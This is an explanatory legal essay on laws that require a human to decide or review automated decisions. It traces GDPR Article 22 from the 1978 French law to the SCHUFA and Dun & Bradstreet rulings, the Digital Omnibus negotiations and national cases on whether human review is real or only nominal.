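# Laws that require a human decision-maker, and whether the human really decides

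## What a human-decision mandate is, and what nominal review means

A human-decision mandate, or mandate for short, is a legal rule requiring a person to make, approve, supervise or, on request, reconsider a decision in which an automated system plays a part. Mandates cover decisions with serious effects on individuals, such as decisions about credit, hiring, welfare and criminal justice. They exist in European data protection and AI law, in Canadian rules for federal agencies and in several American state laws. The difficulty with all of them is that a person can be part of the procedure without deciding anything.

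In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's software turns her income and payment history into a credit score, compares the score with a threshold and recommends refusal. A clerk sees the recommendation on a screen that shows the applicant's name, the score and two buttons. The clerk presses "confirm", and the bank writes to tell the woman that a member of staff has reviewed her application. She had changed jobs, and the software had treated her month without a salary as a lasting loss of income. Her payslips would have shown the mistake, but the clerk did not have them.

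The bank's software provides decision support, meaning that it gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Without the clerk, the refusal would have been a solely automated decision, one with no human involvement that counts in law. The clerk is the reviewer, the person whom a mandate places between the system's output and its effect, or who reconsiders that effect afterwards. The clerk performs nominal review, also known as rubber-stamping, which formally takes place but could not, or in practice does not, change the outcome. Its legal opposite is meaningful human involvement, in which a person has the information, competence, time and power to decide otherwise, and uses them.

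### Three kinds of mandate

Some mandates require a person to make the decision. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, "the final decision must be made by a human" when a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss people who find work through apps, or any equally significant decision about them, according to Mondaq's *The gig is up*. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, 2024, *Directive 2024/2831*).

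Other mandates let the system run but require a person to supervise it and be able to intervene. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, which are those put to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight and penalties, lists what the article requires the supervisor to be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

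A mandate may also apply only after the decision, when the person affected asks someone to reconsider it. Platform workers will have this right, and where a decision infringes their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if it cannot, pay compensation, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024). Green objects that such rights put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or the knowledge to use them. To use such a right, the loan applicant would have to suspect that software had misread her salary, and the bank's letter gives her no reason to.

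Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish deciding from supervising. They call a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if they can stop or change a process that would otherwise continue. The clerk is a gate because no letter goes out before the click, but the clerk approves every file. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They also warn against giving one person both roles without safeguards, because someone who must act to keep a process moving may lose the critical distance that supervision needs.

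### Rules that apply only when no human took part

Mandates also differ in what triggers them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A rule like this applies only if no human is involved. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that 20 take this approach. All 20 protect people affected by solely automated decisions, most often by giving them a right to have a human review the case.

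An organisation that wants to avoid those protections can simply add a person. Under the letter of such a rule, the clerk's click turns an automated refusal into a human one, and the applicant loses the safeguards she would have had against the software alone, even if the clerk did nothing for her. Green sees this as an incentive to introduce superficial oversight, and adds that such rules miss many of the most disputed public systems anyway, because a human usually already makes the final decision in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare.

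Bygrave (2000) addressed this loophole in *Minding the machine* by arguing for a relative reading of "solely": a decision remains automated if nobody actively assessed the system's result before it became the decision, even if the organisation formally attributes it to a person. Regulators have since taken a similar view. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in guidance that Green cites, says that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. The difficulty is then proving whether a person assessed the result and defining what counts as an assessment. Seven of the documents in Green's survey call for "meaningful" human input, but none gives a standard for recognising it.

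If the law instead requires a reviewer who is able to overturn the output, a bank whose clerk cannot do so has breached the rule and gained nothing by hiring the clerk. The European Commission followed this logic in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. One weakness of this approach, according to the same paper, is that a regulator can hardly verify from outside whether the person is really able to override the system. A bank can also comply only on paper, by appointing an overseer and writing a manual but then giving the overseer several hundred files a day.

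### Four conditions of real authority

Legal texts and commentators give overlapping lists of what a reviewer needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a clear role, competence, authority and information. The policy documents in Green's survey suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, should understand how it works, and should consider everything relevant to the case. With time added, these lists reduce to four conditions, and the clerk meets none of them.

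The first is information. A reviewer needs the facts of the case, including those the system did not use, and some account of what produced the output and how reliable it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* specifies that this information should be available when the decision is made. The clerk does not have it, since nothing on the screen helps her or him check the number.

Competence means understanding both the subject and the system. The clerk in the example has never learned how to assess an irregular income, or which kinds of applicant the software tends to misjudge. The usual training in where to click would not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases where the output is known to be wrong, and a clerk who has never seen a wrong score will have trouble recognising one.

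Suppose the bank expects the clerk to process one file a minute, but reading an applicant's payslips and account statements takes ten minutes. The clerk cannot review more than a few files properly without missing the target. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for staff to rely on the system, so the fault lies as much in how the work is organised as in the worker's psychology.

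Finally, the reviewer needs the power to depart from the output without penalty. Formal permission is not enough, because departing may require a written justification and a supervisor's signature while confirming takes one click. The consequences are also uneven. If a clerk grants a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, the default will appear in the clerk's appraisal, but the wrongful rejection of a good customer will not be recorded anywhere. The Platform Work Directive addresses this by requiring that overseers have the "competence, training, and authority" for the task, including for overriding automated decisions, as the National Law Review quotes it. Equinet notes that overseers also have special protection from adverse treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a less demanding measure, which is to require a documented reason for agreement as well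 as for disagreement.

A reviewer needs all four conditions together, since an expert who has the full file but only twenty seconds is in much the same position as the clerk. Meeting all four makes real review possible but does not guarantee it. Green points out that decision-makers in most high-stakes public settings, such as judges, are already free to override the algorithm, and that most of the evidence shows this freedom has not improved outcomes.

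### Automation bias, selective adherence and override

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines the bias more broadly, as over-reliance on AI outputs in general, and discusses the Act's requirement that providers (the bodies that develop systems or place them on the market) enable awareness of it. The research that Green reviews distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

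Strictly speaking, the clerk shows neither, because the clerk had no other information to ignore. If the payslips had been on the screen, confirming the refusal would have been an error of commission. The distinction affects the remedy, because warnings about automation bias may help a reviewer who does not read the file but cannot help one who does not have it.

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. A clerk who distrusts the self-employed might confirm their low scores at once and look for reasons to doubt their high ones. This isn't rubber-stamping, since the clerk does intervene, but the interventions add the clerk's prejudice to any errors the software makes.

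An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output, and the override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which this happens. The rate is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to calculate. A rate near zero can be expected from nominal review, but also from careful review of a very accurate system. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a supervisor who watches and deliberately leaves the system alone is not idle, provided that he or she would have stopped a defective output. A high rate may come from good judgement or from selective adherence. Telling these apart requires knowing which outputs were wrong and whether the reviewers changed them.

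### The purposes claimed for mandates

Defenders of mandates give four main reasons for them. First, a reviewer can catch mistaken or biased predictions. Second, a human decision shows respect for the person. Bygrave suggests that being judged by a machine may in itself harm a person's dignity. Third, a human decision keeps someone accountable. The European Commission feared in 1992 that officials would give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and abdicate their own responsibilities. Fourth, it gives the person a chance to be heard. The Commission had this in mind in 1990 when it warned of institutions that decide solely on someone's "data shadow", the image of that person in the institution's files.

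### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European rule began in France with the *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), the country's first general data protection law. Section 2 covers decisions that involve an appraisal of human conduct. Courts may not base such a decision on any automatic processing that describes the person's profile or personality, while government bodies and private parties may not base one "solely" on it. An official or a bank could therefore make the use of a computer profile lawful by reviewing it, but a judge could not. Section 3 adds a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind a result that someone asserts against you.

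The weaker version, with "solely", is the one that spread, slowly at first. Bygrave counts fewer than a handful of countries with similar provisions before 1995, including France, Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992). The European Commission meanwhile drafted a rule for the whole Community, and its 1992 commentary discusses loans. A bank could lend on the basis of an automated score alone. If the score was negative, however, the bank had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case, which clearly requires more than the clerk's click.

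Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive was the result. It required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and Bygrave breaks it down into four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- somebody, or some system, makes a decision about the person;
- the decision has legal effects or otherwise significantly affects that person;
- it rests solely on automated data processing;
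- the processing is intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it did not apply if any one of its conditions failed. Exceptions covered contracts where the organisation had either granted the person's request or provided safeguards, such as an opportunity to put a point of view, and decisions authorised by a law with its own safeguards. National legislators could choose between an outright ban, as in Belgium, and a right that people had to invoke, as in Norway, which was outside the EU but legislated along the same lines. On Bygrave's reading, even after a successful objection the organisation only had to review its criteria critically, not change them.

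The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced Article 15 with Article 22. In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) thought the new article looked stronger than the old one but had doubts about it. The new article kept the word "solely", which also appears in laws modelled on the GDPR in Brazil, Kenya and elsewhere. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the article to an agency whose credit scores other companies used.

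## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The article also lists three exemptions and the safeguards that apply under them, and restricts the use of sensitive data. Its duties fall on the controller, the body that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data.

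### The elements of the article

According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The 1995 directive had a fourth condition, that the processing be intended to evaluate personal aspects. Article 22 drops that condition and treats such evaluation, which the GDPR calls profiling, as one example of what the processing may include.

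The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Under recital 71, a decision may include a "measure", and the examples given are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own. The CJEU concludes that the term "decision" covers many kinds of act that affect a person, even the calculation of a probability.

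"Solely" is harder to interpret, because the article sets no minimum for human involvement and recital 71 refers only to practices "without any human intervention". Courts and regulators have had to work out their own criteria for when human involvement is real.

A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or duties, for example when an authority withdraws a benefit. Refusing a loan usually changes neither, since a bank is generally free to choose its borrowers. But a refusal can harm the applicant just as much, and Article 22 covers such cases because it also applies to decisions that "similarly significantly" affect a person.

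If all three conditions hold, the controller needs one of these exemptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not mention decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU holds that the authorising law must provide for the same rights. That law must also require the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. Recital 71 adds a right to an explanation of the decision and says that such measures should not concern children,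 but neither point appears in Article 22 itself.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

Article 22 therefore brings in a human at two points. It discourages controllers from making the original decision without a person, and where an exemption allows them to, it generally entitles the affected person to ask for a human reviewer afterwards. A customer who consents to an automated credit check, for example, gives up the human decision but can still ask for a human review. The article does not specify what the reviewer must know or be able to change, so this review can be as nominal as human involvement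 in the original decision.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

The opening words of Article 22 did not settle whether it prohibits solely automated decisions outside the exemptions or only gives each person a right to object. The 1995 directive had left that choice to national legislators, but the GDPR needed a single answer because a regulation applies directly in every member state.

Whether Article 22 is a right to invoke or a prohibition makes a large practical difference. Suppose a lender with no exemption uses software to refuse 1,000 applicants, and ten of them object. If Article 22 is a right to invoke, the lender has to deal with only those ten cases. If it is a prohibition, all 1,000 refusals are unlawful, and a supervisory authority can act even if no applicant has complained.

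The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke. Paragraph 1 uses the phrase "shall have the right", and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects, the people whose data a controller processes. The exemptions favour reading it as a prohibition. If automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected, a controller would have little reason to obtain explicit consent beforehand. Consent might then serve as a waiver of the right to object, but this reading would still leave people unprotected if they did not know that software had made the decision.

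In SCHUFA the CJEU held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle", which applies without anyone having to invoke it individually. The judgment makes this point in a single sentence, citing the opinion of the Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser. But its later reasoning depends on this reading, because the Court goes on to treat automated decisions as forbidden unless an exemption applies.

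### OQ's refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information on consumers' creditworthiness. Its score estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The company assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that he or she will behave as the group's members did.

A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

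OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the CJEU for a preliminary ruling, in which the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case. SCHUFA tried to stop the request, partly by arguing that courts may check only whether an authority has dealt with a complaint properly. The CJEU rejected that argument and held that the authority's decision is open to full judicial review.

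The Wiesbaden court asked whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It thought so, because in its experience the score normally determined whether and on what terms a business would contract with someone. It also saw that OQ could otherwise be unable to get the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR guarantees to people who face automated decisions. SCHUFA could refuse to provide it because SCHUFA made no decision, and the lender, which did make the decision, could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

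On 7 December 2023 the CJEU agreed. It went through the three conditions as follows:

1. The result of a creditworthiness calculation falls within the broad meaning of "decision".
2. The calculation is profiling and, as the question put to the Court already stated, SCHUFA performs it automatically.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court's findings, an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affects the applicant at least significantly.

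The Court then considered the article's purpose. If the score were treated as a preparatory act and only the lender's refusal as a decision, Article 22 would not cover the scoring, even though it largely settled the outcome. The Court called this a risk of circumvention and a "lacuna in legal protection", and it adopted the Wiesbaden court's point about the missing information.

The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Scoring of this kind needs an exemption, and the only possible one the Wiesbaden court saw in national law was section 31 of the German data protection act. The court doubted that section 31 was enough, because it regulates how businesses use credit scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but held that a member state may not authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles. Nor may a member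 state fix in advance the result of weighing a company's interests against an individual's.

### How strong must the reliance be?

The ruling largely removes the human at the bank from the analysis. In almost any scheme where an outside agency supplies a score, someone at the lender could sign the refusal and make it formally a human decision. The CJEU looked at the score's effect on the applicant, so it did not have to find out what the signer had thought or read. If a lender's staff follow the score in nearly every case, adding another signature does not protect the agency from Article 22.

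The test still depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, and the Court did not say how strong that reliance must be. It did not need to measure this, because the Wiesbaden court's question already included the degree of reliance, along with the finding about refusals "in almost all cases".

In this invented example, an agency sends scores to two lenders, North Bank and South Bank. Each lender receives 100 applications with low scores and 100 with high scores. North Bank refuses 97 of its low scorers, and South Bank refuses 50. The table shows two possibilities for how South Bank treats high scorers.

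| Lender | Low scorers refused | High scorers refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 97 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92 |
| South Bank, more lenient with high scorers | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 |
| South Bank, strict with everyone | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 5 |

North Bank seems similar to the lenders in OQ's case. It almost always refuses applicants with low scores and lends to those with high scores, so the agency's calculation of the score very probably counts as a decision.

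South Bank is a harder case, and its refusal rate for low scorers isn't enough to decide it. If it refuses only ten high scorers, a low score makes refusal five times as likely, and the bank could well be said to draw strongly on the score. But an applicant with a low score still has an even chance of approval, which is far from refusal in "almost all cases". If South Bank refuses 45 high scorers, the score hardly affects its decisions, and the agency has probably not made a decision about anyone. A court that looked only at the 50 refusals would treat these two situations alike. It would have to compare low scorers with high scorers, ideally ones whose finances were otherwise similar, since people with low scores also tend to have other problems that a careful lender would notice.

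Even North Bank's figures have more than one possible explanation. Its staff may confirm every low score without opening the file, or they may spend twenty minutes on each application, ignore the score and refuse 97 people because those people cannot repay. The outcomes would be identical, and override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. One test would be to give the staff a sample of files without scores. If they still refused about 97 of the same 100 people, the score would have added very little.

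A lender's overall approval rate does not always show how it treated a particular applicant. Half of South Bank's low scorers receive loans, perhaps because an experienced employee reviews their files while a hurried colleague refuses the rest on the score alone. An applicant whose file went to the hurried colleague lost her loan because of the score. The judgment does not make clear whether the lender's general practice counts or its conduct in the individual case. If only the general practice counts, she would have to argue that South Bank's own refusal was a solely automated decision. That would again raise the question of whether the clerk was involved enough for the decision not to be solely automated, which the CJEU left open for lenders such as OQ's.

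The agency also has a problem, because it calculates the score before the lender acts and may send the same number to both banks. The same calculation could then be a prohibited decision in relation to North Bank but ordinary preparation in relation to South Bank. An agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 could ask its customers to declare that they do not rely mainly on its scores. Such declarations would be easy to make, and nobody could check them without access to the banks' files.

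Proof is even harder for an applicant, who sees one refusal and knows nothing about the other 199 applications. The CJEU reiterated in the same judgment that controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles. The agency must do this for its scoring, but the lenders hold the figures that show reliance on the scores. OQ had the benefit of the Wiesbaden court's findings on how banks use scores. Without such findings, an applicant would need a regulator or a judge to obtain the lenders' data.

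Treating the agency as the decision-maker raises two further questions. The first is which exemption the agency can use. OQ had no contract with SCHUFA, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" controller, so an agency might argue that the loan contract with the bank is enough. The Court did not discuss this. The second question concerns the safeguards. Paragraph 3 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", which for the score means an employee of the agency. That employee could correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but could not grant the loan, so the applicant would have to go back to the bank and hope that it reconsidered.

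It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond outside agencies. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and its formal answer concerns a score that a credit information agency sends to another party. When a bank calculates its own scores, as in the loan example at the beginning, no outside agency is involved. The argument about missing information is weaker there, because the bank both makes the decision and knows how the score is calculated. The argument about circumvention applies just as well, because a clerk who always confirms the bank's own score protects the applicant no more than one who always confirms SCHUFA's.

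### The explanation that a person can demand

After SCHUFA, people could seek "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the ruling did not specify what that information must contain. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate the customer's creditworthiness as insufficient.

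The Court held that the customer could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty if the recipient will not understand it. It may be enough to tell the recipient how far different data would have changed the result.

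An explanation of this last kind would help the loan applicant whose month between two jobs looked like a lasting loss of income. If the bank told her that she would have passed the threshold with a salary recorded for that month, she could see the mistake and produce her payslips. A list of forty variables and their weights might be more complete, but she would be less likely to find the error in it. The Court itself said that people need to understand a decision before they can effectively express their view on it or contest it under Article 22.

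The ruling also restricts the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used against OQ. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever the information involves a trade secret.

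All of this still depends on the uncertain threshold in SCHUFA. Article 15 guarantees the information "at least" where there is automated decision-making as defined in Article 22. North Bank's applicants can therefore demand that the agency explain their scores, but the agency can tell South Bank's applicants that its score was only one factor. South Bank's applicants may need the explanation just as much, particularly if their files were among those that nobody read.

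### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that it said would simplify the EU's digital laws (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Commission wanted Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of being worded as a right. It also wanted to make the contract exemption easier to use by clarifying that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

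A reasonable argument supports the clarification. A person could make almost any decision that software makes about a loan or a job application, only more slowly and at greater cost. If that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exemption would hardly ever apply, and its presence in the article would be hard to explain. A lender that receives thousands of online applications a day has a legitimate interest in knowing whether it may automate its decisions on them.

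However, the argument may remove most of the meaning of "necessary". A lender always has to decide on an application before signing a contract, and an employer always has to decide whom to hire. If the decision has to be necessary but its automation does not, lenders and employers could rely on the exemption almost routinely. Applicants would keep the safeguards of paragraph 3, including human intervention, but would have to ask for them after being refused.

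European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil society organisations, was among the proposal's opponents. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that unions, consumer organisations and many civil society groups condemned the whole package as the greatest setback for digital fundamental rights.

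The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, soon moved away from the Commission's version. Its rotating presidency circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. EDRi welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

The contract exemption could still change, however. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the presidency wrote that, as several governments had asked, its second compromise still treats Article 22 as a right of the individual and as a "prohibition with limited exemptions". Under a new recital 38, an automated decision could nonetheless count as necessary for a contract even if the decision could also be made without relying solely on automated processing.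 The presidency regarded this as a clarification that would make the exemption easier to apply.

The Council of the EU's revised text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), follows the same approach. Its recital 38 begins with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, then explains that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The compromise keeps the article's form but adopts the Commission's position on the point that probably matters most to lenders and employers.

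The clarification is weaker in a recital than it would be as an amendment to the article, because a recital cannot override the provision it explains. It would still carry weight, since the CJEU relied on recital 71 in SCHUFA to interpret "decision" broadly and to identify the safeguards that national law must contain. A bank defending its software could cite recital 38 in the same way. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the recital with a prohibition whose exemptions are supposed to be limited.

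Governments had expected to agree on a common position at the end of June. The presidency took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from an industry association that had supported the delay. Two more drafts followed under the Irish presidency, on 3 September and 2 October. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* shows how much the drafts could change, at least on another subject. A clause on AI training was in the articles in February, moved to a recital in May and returned to the articles in September.

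The Council of the EU settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither White's report nor the summary by SCL, an association of technology lawyers, mentions Article 22 among the changes to the GDPR. This is consistent with the governments having kept the prohibition, but it does not show whether the recital on contracts survived the autumn drafts, or in what words. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

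The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. On 25 June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament needs a mandate before it can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission, and Rudl expects it to agree on one in February 2027. Until an amendment takes effect, the current Article 22 continues to apply as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

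## How courts and regulators tell real review from nominal review

In SCHUFA, the CJEU assessed the score and did not have to examine the role of the bank employee who refused OQ's loan. National courts and data protection authorities have had to examine the role of people in that position, in cases about jobseekers, bank customers, students and applicants for gun licences. Their common reference is the guidelines on automated decisions (WP251rev.01) that the EU's data protection authorities issued jointly in 2017. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who makes only a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

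*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) surveys more than 70 rulings, enforcement decisions and opinions up to April 2022. It quotes a further test from the guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if a "human being reviews and takes account of other factors" in making it. A court can check a reviewer's authority and competence from job descriptions and training records before the reviewer has decided anything, but it needs evidence from actual cases to find out whether the reviewer took account of other factors.

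Some cases are easy to decide under either test. Before the GDPR applied, French universities admitted students through two algorithms. One ranked applicants by place of residence, order of preference and family situation, and the other made offers from that ranking. University staff could not influence the offers, so the French authority ordered a procedure with meaningful human intervention. Cases are harder when a reviewer formally has the final say.

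### The Austrian job-chances score

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) began developing such a system, AMAS, in 2016. It estimates how likely a jobseeker is to work for a certain number of days within a set period. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), AMAS uses data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career. It then places the jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low chances. AMAS does not use information about motivation, debt, addiction or housing, which an adviser would have to ask about.

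The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but objected that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and were therefore not open to review. It also objected that an adviser might still rely on the score alone in individual cases, and feared that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

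The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, judging the review by the instructions given to advisers. The guidelines, which the court considered binding within the AMS, required advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The AMS had also trained them not to accept the score without question. The court declined to examine whether advisers would still do that, because it saw this as a question about the AMS's duty to prevent misuse, not about whether the processing was lawful.

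The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It pointed out that in SCHUFA, too, the lender made the final decision on the loan. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not group people exclusively by their scores, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered, how much those factors counted, or how the AMS intended advisers to use the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore sent the case back for a new hearing.

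Those missing findings mattered because if AMAS itself made automated decisions, the AMS would need a law authorising them. The supreme court saw no suitable provision in the statute governing the employment service.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after a closer look at the advisers' work. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports these findings:

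- an adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing his or her chances;
- the AMS had trained advisers to make their own assessment, and they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score;
- advisers could see an explanation of the grouping and ask a specialist in their office to check a doubtful result;
- AMAS could not overwrite an adviser's correction;
- the AMS monitored corrections, so that it could intervene if advisers accepted scores routinely.

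This is much better evidence than the instructions alone. An adviser who has met the jobseeker has information that AMAS lacks, and monitoring can reveal advisers who never use their power to change a score. Still, most of the findings describe how the AMS had arranged the review. PPC Land reports no finding on how often advisers changed a score during the pilot, which began in late 2018. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that nothing indicated AMS advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. But the absence of such signs is weak evidence if nobody has measured what the advisers did.

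It may now be too late to measure whether staff at Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) really reviewed the results of its algorithm, AMAS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the AMAS data after the system was banned, and that the project is over. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record in an EU agency's database, notes that the ruling supports continued use of AMAS, but that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

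The same authority decided a credit case later that month. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, an energy supplier had rejected a customer solely because of an automated credit assessment, and the authority held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made a prohibited automated decision. The AMAS process had at least included an adviser, an interview and a way to correct the score.

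### Instructions, judgement and defaults

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams and scored the likelihood that they were cheating. In May 2021, Portugal's data protection authority found that this profiling and scoring breached the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary. The university had also argued that the decisions were not fully automated, because professors would decide whether to investigate a student or invalidate an exam. The authority answered that teachers without guidance on interpreting the scores, or criteria for acting on them, might come to "validate the systems' decisions as a rule". A professor cannot really review a score without knowing what raised it.

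The Spanish authority applied a less demanding test in its CaixaBank decision of January 2021. The bank profiled customers to set prices and grant credit. The authority found that Article 22 did not apply because employees made the individual decisions using their own judgement. It found this even though the bank had asked customers for consent and promised them human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome, which are typical safeguards for solely automated decisions. The authority still fined the bank €6 million for informing customers poorly and failing to obtain valid consent.

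Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna call this reliance on employees' own judgement an outlier because the criterion is subjective. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a Corvinus University study of national decisions, Mike (2026) instead treats CaixaBank as a case in which the human contribution was demonstrable and determined the outcome. That seems too generous. The earlier survey gives the employees' judgement as the authority's reason but mentions no test of whether they had exercised it, and almost any bank could make the same claim about its staff.

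Mike derives a stricter standard from the national decisions: reviewers need guidance for interpreting the output, authority to depart from that output and a practical opportunity to do so. He doubts that merely claiming human review would be enough for content moderation involving millions of items a day. In 2022 the Spanish authority accepted the dating app Grindr's explanation that employees analysed automated warnings before blocking accounts. Under Mike's standard, it would also have had to ask what guidance the employees used and whether they had time to disagree. His claim that SCHUFA confirmed this standard overstates the ruling, since the CJEU set no criteria for a reviewer at the bank.

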